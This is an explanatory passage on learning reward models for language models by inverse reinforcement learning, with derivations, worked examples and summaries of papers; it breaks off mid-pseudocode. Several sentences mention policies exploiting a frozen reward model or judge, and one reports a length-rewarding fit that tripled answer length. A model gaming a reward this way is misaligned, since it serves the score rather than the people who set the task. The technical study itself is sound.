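# Learning reward models for language models by inverse reinforcement learning

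## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why use it to train a language model?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a rule that gives behaviour a numerical score, from examples of good behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well under it. In IRL, the algorithm starts with the behaviour of an expert whose reward function is unknown and searches for a reward function that would explain that behaviour. Researchers first developed IRL for tasks such as driving, which many people can do but few could score with a formula. Since 2024, they have increasingly applied it to large language models, where the examples are texts and the expert may be a person or a stronger model.

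### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word: Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which a model may handle as "learn" and "-ing". At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability (Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens), draws one and appends it to the text. The probability of a whole output $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of these single probabilities:

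$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Reinforcement learning treats a sequence of choices as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a transition rule and a reward. For text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends the action to the state. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the state is "The color of the sky". The action "is" changes the state to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" completes the sentence. The process stops when the model generates a special end token or reaches a length limit.

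The transition is deterministic because appending a token such as "is" to a given text always yields the same new text, whereas a robot's action can have different results if a wheel slips. All the randomness comes from the policy, the rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Here the policy is the language model. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, and anyone who can run the model can produce as many rollouts as their computing budget allows.

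What text generation lacks is the reward. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and nothing comparable arrives at the end of a paragraph. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe language generation as a decision process with its reward function missing, which someone has to build from data. (Many decision processes also include a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Work on language models often drops it, so that a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300.)

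### Training without a reward, and with one

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does without a reward altogether. It needs demonstrations, each of them a prompt with the expert's output, such as "Where is the capital of the US?" with "Washington, DC". Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to give the demonstrations high probability:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

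Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning, and an early self-driving system called ALVINN used it in 1988 to learn to imitate human drivers. During SFT, the policy predicts each token from the expert's preceding tokens, but in use it continues text that it wrote itself. In theory, this mismatch can cause early mistakes to lead to later ones.

Reinforcement learning works on the policy's own rollouts. It scores each one and shifts probability towards those that score well. For language models the usual objective has two terms:

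$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the model that engineers usually save before this stage begins. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved by averaging, over its outputs, the log ratio of the probabilities that the new and reference policies give them. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well.

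Three algorithms do most of this work:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict the reward from each state, reinforces tokens that lead to more than the prediction, and limits how far one update can move the policy.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the second network: it samples several rollouts for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
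- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each rollout's reward with the mean of the other rollouts for the same prompt.

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, GRPO credits the two successes with +1 and the two failures with −1, while RLOO credits them with +2/3 and −2/3. Both algorithms need only a numerical reward for each rollout, and that reward can come from any source.

### The usual sources of reward

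For chat assistants, the reward mostly comes from human preferences. Annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, someone asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other begins "Just say you were busy". A reward model, a network that scores outputs, then learns to reproduce such choices. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers answer $y^+$ to $y^-$ for prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training a language model on this reward with reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

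Choosing between answers is easier than writing an ideal one, so preference labels scale better than asking users for ideal answers. But Sun and van der Schaar list several drawbacks of preference labels, including noise and ambiguity, high annotation costs and the privacy risk of showing data to annotators. Any reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes has a further problem. As Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, the policy's outputs can move away from those the reward model was trained on, and optimisation then finds outputs that the reward model overrates.

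Mathematics and programming allow a firmer training signal from a verifier, which automatically checks correctness by matching the final answer against a known one or running tests on the code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produced the long, self-correcting chains of reasoning in models such as DeepSeek-R1, but some tasks have no verifier. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) lists analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis among them, partly because acceptable answers vary so widely. Bou and colleagues add experimental protocols, since a specialist may recognise a well-designed one at a glance but be unable to write a scoring rule for it. A language model with a written rubric can grade such outputs, but good rubrics often require domain expertise, and a policy trained directly against a frozen judge may learn to exploit it.

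Preference labels and verifiers normally score a whole output, and that can be too coarse. Take a small problem. Ann buys four notebooks at £3 each, pays with a £20 note and splits the change equally between two children; how much does each child get? A policy writes:

1. The notebooks cost 4 × 3 = 12.
2. The change is 20 − 12 = 6.
3. Each child gets 6 ÷ 2 = 3.

The second line should give 8, which makes the right answer 4. An outcome reward is one score for the whole output, here 0. If other rollouts did better, training lowers the probability of all three lines, including the first, which is correct. A process reward scores single steps or tokens, so line 1 can get a 1 and line 2 a 0. Labelling schemes differ on how to score a step like line 3, which divides correctly but starts from a wrong number. Outcome rewards can also be too high. If line 3 had read 6 ÷ 2 = 4, the two mistakes would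 have cancelled out and the solution would have received full marks.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put both kinds into one formula:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\, r(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The switch $m_t$ is 1 if the score of token $t$ counts and 0 otherwise. The reward is fully dense if $m_t$ is 1 for every token, and is an outcome reward if it is 1 only for the last token.

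A process reward model (PRM) needs labels for individual steps, which are the most expensive kind to collect. People or strong models can mark every line of every solution. Alternatively, an automatic method can run many completions from each intermediate step and label the step by their outcomes. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, object that this method is slow, requires a policy to run from each step, and still depends on a reward for the final outcome.

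### Working back from behaviour to reward

Demonstrations carry no scores, but an expert who wrote them was presumably trying to do something well. IRL exploits that presumption. Given demonstrations from an expert policy $\pi_E$, it seeks a reward under which the expert is near-optimal, meaning that no other policy earns much more:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \varepsilon$$

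The small allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for an expert's occasional mistakes. A reward of zero for everything also satisfies the condition, because all policies then earn the same reward. Every IRL method therefore needs another criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit.

The 2017 paper *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces inverse reinforcement learning to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill, and finding out what reward a natural system optimises. They described all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, found that there were many, and proposed picking one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones.

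Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004) turned this into a training method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their running example, highway driving, a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could write down the weights. Replaying an expert's trajectory would not help, because the traffic is different every time. They therefore assumed the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \phi$, and alternated two steps. The first step estimates the weights by choosing those under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. The second uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. The loop ends when the margin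 is small.

The method comes with a guarantee, and the reason for it is short. Let $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ be the discounted feature totals that the expert and the learner collect on average. If the two lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, then for any true weights of length at most 1

$$|w \cdot \mu_E - w \cdot \mu| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu_E - \mu\| \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

so the learner does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown standard. Nothing in the argument requires the guessed weights to be right. Abbeel and Ng say plainly that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward behind it is the expert's own.

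Abbeel and Ng still had to choose the features by hand. From 2016, adversarial methods replaced these features with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish expert behaviour from the policy's, and used its output as the reward. Researchers first showed that these methods worked on control tasks. They applied them to recurrent text generators by 2018 and to small pretrained language models by 2021, as Bou and colleagues recount, and then to large models. Training still alternates between teaching the reward model to rate the expert's outputs above the policy's and training the policy on that reward.

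Asking people to write ideal answers at scale is prohibitively expensive, in Sun and van der Schaar's judgement, and preference labels became popular for that reason. But demonstrations are cheap where they already exist or where a stronger model can write them. For example, Cai and colleagues point to highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, and Bou and colleagues used the abstracts of grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

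### What an explicit reward is good for

SFT can use the same demonstrations much more simply, so IRL has to offer more than a copied policy. Abbeel and Ng appealed to the founding assumption of reinforcement learning, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For language models, the reward has more concrete benefits. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) observes that SFT produces no explicit objective to optimise, examine or use for selecting outputs. An SFT policy assigns every output a probability, but how likely the policy is to write a text is a doubtful measure of how good the text is.

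A reward model can score outputs that no expert ever saw, so it can score the policy's new rollouts during training. It can also be used after training in best-of-N sampling, where the policy generates N answers and the reward model picks one, with no change to the policy's weights. With 16 samples, Fanconi and colleagues raised the share of problems solved by up to 17.4 percentage points over a single answer. Their reward also scores individual tokens, so they could use it to find the first wrong step in a solution, with up to 86.1% accuracy.

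Wiliński and colleagues got less from reranking. Their discriminator separated expert answers from policy answers well, scoring a random expert answer above a random policy answer about 83% of the time for adult users and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 policy answers, its choice beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. Ranking answers from the same policy is a different task from telling them apart from expert answers, and these 16 answers were much alike.

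Engineers can also add other terms to a separate reward. Wu and colleagues give the example of an expert that reasons soundly but at needless length, as DeepSeek-R1 often does. SFT would train the model to copy the padding along with the reasoning. With a recovered reward, an engineer can add a length penalty to train the model towards concise solutions, or add a reward for a type of question that the expert handles badly.

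Finally, people can inspect a reward before they trust it, at least when it is simple. Wiliński and colleagues built theirs from eight named features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The fitted coefficients on length were positive for both audiences, which suggested that the policy might earn reward just by writing more. When they froze this reward and trained an SFT model on it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. A large neural network reward model has no such list of coefficients to inspect.

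## How can a reward be fitted to unscored demonstrations?

IRL has to choose among the rewards that would make the expert near-optimal. Many methods for language models use a formula that turns any reward function into a probability for every possible output, and choose the reward under which the demonstrations would have been most probable. A reward of zero for every output does badly by this measure, because it makes the expert's answers no more probable than they were before.

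### From rewards to probabilities

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out such a formula to predict taxi drivers' routes, using about 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh. Drivers take wrong turns and disagree with each other, so often no single reward makes the recorded trips both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. Many different mixtures of routes also satisfy Abbeel and Ng's condition that the learner should collect the same average features as the expert. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one that still matches the demonstrations, so that it would include no preference between routes beyond what the data require.

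The exponential form follows from this choice. To maximise the entropy $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ while holding the average of the features $\phi(y)$ fixed, one attaches a multiplier $w$ to each feature and sets the derivative to zero. The result is that $\log p(y)$ equals $w\cdot\phi(y)$ plus a constant. If the reward is $r(y) = w\cdot\phi(y)$, then

$$p(y) = \frac{\exp(r(y))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \exp(r(y')).$$

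Outputs with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by $e$, or about 2.7. The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Economists use a closely related model of choice, the logit model, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists assume, however, that people always pick the best option and that their choices look random because they know things the observer does not. An expert's second-best answer may therefore be a mistake, or it may reflect a consideration missing from the data, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

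The model compares whole outputs, which matters when several of them share a beginning. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which set off along the same road. Their model gives each route a third of the probability. A model that applied the exponential rule separately at each junction, scoring each turn by its best continuation, would give the lone route a half and the other two a quarter each. The same would happen to three equally good answers if two of them began with the same word. On held-out taxi trips, the difference between the two models was small. The most probable route under the whole-route model covered 78.8% of the distance that drivers drove, against at most 77.7% for the junction-by-junction model. A model that always predicted the fastest route covered 72.4%.

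For text, maximum entropy needs one change. The most evenly spread distribution over texts consists of random tokens, so it makes a poor default. Methods for language models therefore usually start from the reference policy and ask for the smallest departure from it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

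This is also the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if it optimised perfectly. Cai and colleagues prove it by solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. So the same formula is both a statistical model of the expert and the target of policy training.

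### The gradient of the likelihood

Let the reward model have parameters $\psi$. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r_\psi(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\psi(x)\right].$$

The first term does not involve the reward. The second grows as the demonstrations' rewards rise, and the third stops the reward model from simply raising every reward at once, since $\log Z$ would then rise by the same amount. Differentiating the third term gives

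$$\nabla_\psi\log Z_\psi(x) = \frac{1}{Z_\psi(x)}\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\psi(x,y')}{\beta}\right)\frac{\nabla_\psi r_\psi(x,y')}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\left[\nabla_\psi r_\psi(x,y')\right],$$

because the factors in front of the gradient are exactly the probabilities under $\pi^*$. Altogether,

$$\nabla_\psi L = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_\psi r_\psi(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y'\sim\pi^*}\left[\nabla_\psi r_\psi(x,y')\right]\Big).$$

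Each step raises the reward of what the expert wrote and lowers the reward of what the currently optimal policy writes, without anyone having to label the policy's outputs as bad. If the policy writes an answer exactly as often as the expert does, the two changes cancel. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the difference between the expert's and the policy's average features. This is zero when the averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

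### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the expert chooses them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The reference policy is uniform, $\beta$ is 1, and each answer has its own adjustable reward that starts at zero. The gradient for each answer is then the expert's probability minus the policy's. After every gradient step of size 1, the policy moves all the way to its new optimum.

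| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Policy at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| First gradient | +0.367 | −0.133 | −0.233 |
| Policy after one step | 46% | 28% | 25% |
| Second gradient | +0.236 | −0.081 | −0.155 |
| Policy after two steps | 55% | 24% | 20% |
| Final rewards | 1.07 | −0.19 | −0.88 |

B's reward falls at first, even though the expert sometimes chooses B, because the policy chooses it more often. The gradient reaches zero when the policy matches the expert. At that point $r_A - r_B = \ln(0.7/0.2) = \ln 3.5 \approx 1.25$ and $r_B - r_C = \ln(0.2/0.1) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The data determine only these differences. Adding 5 to all three rewards would leave the policy unchanged, and for text the added constant can differ for each prompt.

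The gaps also depend on the reference policy. If that policy had chosen the answers 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, B's reward would be 0.69 points below C's, although the expert picks B twice as often. The fitted reward measures how the expert departs from the reference policy, so an answer that the reference policy overproduces gets a low reward even if it is fairly good. Reusing the reward with another reference policy will therefore produce a different policy.

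SFT would also reach 70%, 20% and 10% here, without fitting a reward first. Giving each answer its own reward only records the expert's frequencies in another form. Fitting a reward first can help only when the reward model scores answers it has never seen.

### Why nobody can compute the sum for text

The second half of the gradient needs either samples from $\pi^*$ or the value of $Z$. Ziebart and colleagues could compute what they needed with dynamic programming, on a road network with over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination and stores, for each segment, the total of the exponentiated rewards over all onward routes. Routes that meet at a junction share the rest of the calculation, so the cost grows with the size of the map, although the number of routes grows exponentially. (Road networks have stayed a good fit for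 IRL: Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips.)

In text, the state is everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state and can't share computation. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ possible outputs of 100 tokens, and reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore call the exact calculation intractable for language models.

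### Guided cost learning

Robotics had met the same obstacle. A robot arm moves through a continuous space, and engineers often have no exact model of what its movements will do. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore estimated $Z$ from samples. (They learned a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.) In the notation for text, the estimate rests on an identity that holds for any policy $\pi$ that gives every output some probability:

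$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[w(x,y)\right], \qquad w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r_\psi(x,y)/\beta)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $w$ is an importance weight. It counts an output more heavily if the sampling policy produces it too rarely, and less heavily if the policy produces it too often. With $N$ demonstrations $y_i$ and some rollouts $y'_j$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\psi L \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_\psi r_\psi(x,y_i) - \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\nabla_\psi r_\psi(x,y'_j)}{\sum_j w_j}\right).$$

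In the three-answer example, suppose that the policy stays uniform after the first reward step and that three rollouts yield A, B and C once each. Their weights are 1.44, 0.88 and 0.79, or 46%, 28% and 25% of the total. These shares match the probabilities under the optimal policy, and computing them doesn't require training that policy. Without the weights, each rollout would count for a third, the gradient would stay at +0.367, −0.133 and −0.233, and the differences between the rewards would grow without limit. Some earlier methods left out the weights. Finn, Levine and Abbeel showed that this produces an inconsistent estimate of the likelihood and fails to recover good cost functions.

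Weighting can only correct the proportions of outputs that the policy produces. If the policy never writes a correct proof, the estimate leaves correct proofs out. Earlier methods drew all their samples from one fixed distribution. The ideal distribution to draw from is $\pi^*$, and reinforcement learning on the current reward moves the policy towards it. Guided cost learning therefore trains the policy together with the cost, which is the negative of the reward. It draws samples from the current policy, updates the cost on all the samples collected so far, improves the policy by a limited step, and repeats.

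If the policy reaches $\pi^*$, every weight equals $Z$, so the weights cancel and leave a plain difference between expert outputs and rollouts. Cai and colleagues' basic algorithm uses this difference and relies on policy training to keep the policy close to $\pi^*$. Wu and colleagues keep the weights, although on long outputs a few of them can outweigh the rest.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel also had to add the demonstrations to the pool of samples when batches were small. Without this step the objective frequently became unbounded, because if no rollout resembles a demonstration, training can raise the demonstrations' rewards without limit and leave the estimate of $Z$ unchanged. But the weight of a demonstration depends on the expert's probability of producing it, which is unknown, so they approximated it with a Gaussian distribution fitted to the demonstrated movements.

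With 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, their PR2 robot placed a dish in a rack in every trial, while an earlier method with fixed samples never succeeded. When pouring almonds into a cup, the robot succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 10% for the earlier method. A cost function they wrote by hand for the dish task had produced an aggressive movement that cracked a plate. However, when they used the finished cost function for pouring to train new policies for new cup positions, success fell to 34%. They had trained the policies that reached 84.7% while the cost function was still changing.

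### Training a classifier instead

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should recover a reward at all if the goal is a policy. Their method, GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the generator is the policy. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert, and training adjusts it to maximise

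$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\left[\log D(x,y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log(1 - D(x,y))\right].$$

(Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round and classify single actions, but the objective has the same form for whole texts.) The policy then receives the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which is high when the classifier assigns a high probability that the expert wrote the text.

For a given policy, the best classifier is $D^* = \pi_E/(\pi_E+\pi)$. Against the uniform policy in the three-answer example, it scores A at 0.68, B at 0.38 and C at 0.23, so policy training shifts probability towards A. Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between policy and expert, a measure of distance that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Policy training reduces this divergence, and none of these steps involves a partition function.

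Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, its policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. They matched the expert at controlling a humanoid, where behaviour cloning never got past 60%. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL generally needed few demonstrations, but it took about as many trials as training the experts on the true reward.

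Ho and Ermon also proved that, in general, the rewards IRL finds are the Lagrange multipliers of a constrained problem, which is to find the highest-entropy policy that chooses each action in each state as often as the expert does. The reward for an action in a state rises when the policy chooses it too seldom and falls when the policy chooses it too often, as in the table above.

However, exact matching is useless with a finite set of demonstrations. If the sample contained no C, maximising the likelihood would lower C's reward without limit, and the policy would stop choosing C. For text, nearly every good answer is missing from the data. The reward must therefore come from a restricted family of functions, or training must penalise extreme rewards, so that raising the score of one sound proof also raises the scores of similar proofs. The derivation does not show how a reward network will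 generalise, so this has to be tested empirically.

### Where the two objectives meet

Fitting a likelihood and training a classifier look like different procedures, but Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that they agree for a particular form of discriminator. The trick is to build in what one already knows. A language model can report the probability of any output, so the classifier need not learn $\pi(y\mid x)$. Let $p_\psi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r_\psi(x,y)/\beta)/Z$ be the model of the expert, with $Z$ as a number to be learned, and set

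$$D_\psi(x,y) = \frac{p_\psi(y\mid x)}{p_\psi(y\mid x) + \pi(y\mid x)}.$$

(The original has no reference policy, but adding one leaves the argument intact.) The log-odds of this discriminator are

$$\ell = \log\frac{D_\psi}{1-D_\psi} = \frac{r_\psi}{\beta} + \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \log Z - \log\pi.$$

Compared with an ordinary classifier, the network's output gets two known terms added to it before the final sigmoid.

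The proof takes a few lines. The derivative of $\log D_\psi$ is $(1-D_\psi)\nabla\ell$, and the derivative of $\log(1-D_\psi)$ is $-D_\psi\nabla\ell$. The reward's parameters enter $\ell$ only through $r_\psi/\beta$, so the gradient of the classification objective is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[(1-D_\psi)\nabla_\psi r_\psi\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[D_\psi\nabla_\psi r_\psi\right]\Big) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\nabla_\psi r_\psi\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[2D_\psi\,\nabla_\psi r_\psi\right]\Big),$$

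where $\mu$ is a pool of half demonstrations and half rollouts. Now

$$2D_\psi = \frac{p_\psi}{\tfrac12 p_\psi + \tfrac12\pi}$$

is the importance weight for sampling from that pool when one wants an average under $p_\psi$, with $p_\psi$ standing in for the expert's unknown probabilities. The expression is therefore the gradient of guided cost learning with the demonstrations added to the samples. Setting the derivative with respect to $\log Z$ to zero makes the weights average 1, and $Z$ then equals the importance-weighted estimate of the partition function.

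The policy's side agrees too. If the policy's reward is the log-odds $\ell$, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\psi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) - \log Z,$$

which is the ordinary KL-penalised objective up to constants. Wu and colleagues restate the equivalence for language models as one of their propositions.

The equality holds for the *estimated* likelihood gradient, which can differ from the true one. At the start of the three-answer example, $D_\psi$ is 0.5 for all three answers, and the classification gradient is +0.183, −0.067 and −0.117, exactly half the true likelihood gradient. This factor of one half appears whenever the policy is optimal for the current reward, and a larger learning rate compensates for it. If the policy is not yet optimal for that reward, the two gradients can also point in different directions,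 though both are zero once $p_\psi$ matches the expert.

A model whose output probabilities can be computed can learn from demonstrations by SFT, without a reward model. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that SFT suits a policy with enough capacity to represent everything the expert does. With a smaller policy, maximising likelihood forces it to cover every kind of demonstration, even if that means putting probability on nonsense in between. Training on a reward instead concentrates the policy on outputs that score well, but makes them less varied. The argument assumes that the reward model is more flexible than the policy, which they think is reasonable because scoring an output is easier than generating it. They ran no experiments of their own.

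*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* put the idea to the test a year later, and the version that classifies whole trajectories did badly. On a simulated swimming task it scored −10.6, where random actions scored −11.5 and the expert 141.1. A discriminator of whole trajectories overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor signal. The paper's own method, AIRL, applies the same form of discriminator to single steps:

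$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

It scored 139.1. When the policy matches the expert, $f(s,a)$ equals $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, which for text is the log-probability that the expert would write this token next. This is an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the situation it starts from, and it already includes the consequences of the action later on. (A refinement of AIRL tries to separate out a reward that still works in a changed environment.)

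### What an ordinary classifier changes

Many adversarial methods leave out the policy's probability and train a plain classifier, as GAIL does. The designer must then choose which function of the classifier's output to use as the reward. One option is the log-odds, which for a perfect classifier equal $\log(\pi_E/\pi)$ and can take any value. Cai and colleagues' derivation instead uses the probability $D$. Substituting $D$ into the likelihood gradient gives the critic, their name for the discriminator, a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so the same reinforcement-learning algorithm can train both the critic and the policy.

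The drawback is that the reward must lie between 0 and 1. By the formula for $\pi^*$, such a reward can make one answer at most $\exp(1/\beta)$ times as probable as another that the reference policy rates equally. With $\beta = 1$ the limit is 2.7, so no such reward could reproduce the expert in the example, who prefers A to C by seven to one. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the limit to 7.4.

A plain classifier's best scores also change with every policy update. In the example, they start at 0.68, 0.38 and 0.23, and when the policy matches the expert they are 0.5 for all three answers. Equal scores cannot rank answers or train a new policy, which is why users of GAIL discard the discriminator and keep the policy. When the policy's probability is built into the classifier, the best reward doesn't depend on the policy, and the reward gaps in the example stay at $\ln 3.5$ and $\ln 2$. Finn,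 Christiano and colleagues expected this independence to make training more stable.

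## How do policy and reward updates alternate, and do they converge?

The likelihood gradient for the reward requires outputs from the policy that is optimal for the current reward, but each reward update changes which policy is optimal. Training therefore has to update the policy as the reward changes, and whether it converges depends on how much and how quickly each model changes.

### One optimisation inside another

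Optimisation theorists call this a bilevel problem. The upper level chooses the reward model's parameters $\psi$, and the lower level finds the best policy for that reward:

$$\max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi^*_\psi(y\mid x)\right] \quad\text{where}\quad \pi^*_\psi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_\psi(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

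The upper level has the same objective as SFT, but it can change the policy only through the reward, while SFT adjusts the policy's parameters directly. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with one demonstration, three possible answers and a uniform reference policy. SFT moves all the probability to the demonstrated answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the bilevel solution with $\beta = 1$ gives that answer 58% and each of the others 21%. The difference nearly disappears when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the paper's experiments, the same formula gives the demonstrated answer 99.99%.

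Bilevel problems are usually expensive. A change in the reward shifts the best policy, and calculating that shift normally requires the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the lower-level objective. For a policy with a billion parameters, this matrix has $10^{18}$ entries. Li and colleagues show that learning from demonstrations avoids it. The best value the lower level can reach is $\beta\log Z$, so a maximum over policies can take the place of the partition function in the likelihood. Up to constants, the problem becomes

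$$\max_\psi\,\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[r_\psi(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y'\sim\pi}\left[r_\psi(x,y')\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The reward update widens the gap between the average rewards of expert and policy outputs. The policy update narrows it by raising the average reward of the policy's outputs, subject to the KL penalty. The policy is at a minimum of the objective, so small changes to the policy barely affect the objective's value. The Hessian therefore drops out of the reward's gradient, which can be computed with the policy held fixed.

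### The loop

In outline, training goes like this:

```
start with a policy π (usually after SFT) and a reward model r
repeat:
    draw prompts x, with the expert's outputs y
    generate an output y' for each prompt with the current π
    reward step: adjust r to raise r(x, y) - r(x, y')
    policy step: adjust π to raise its own expected reward
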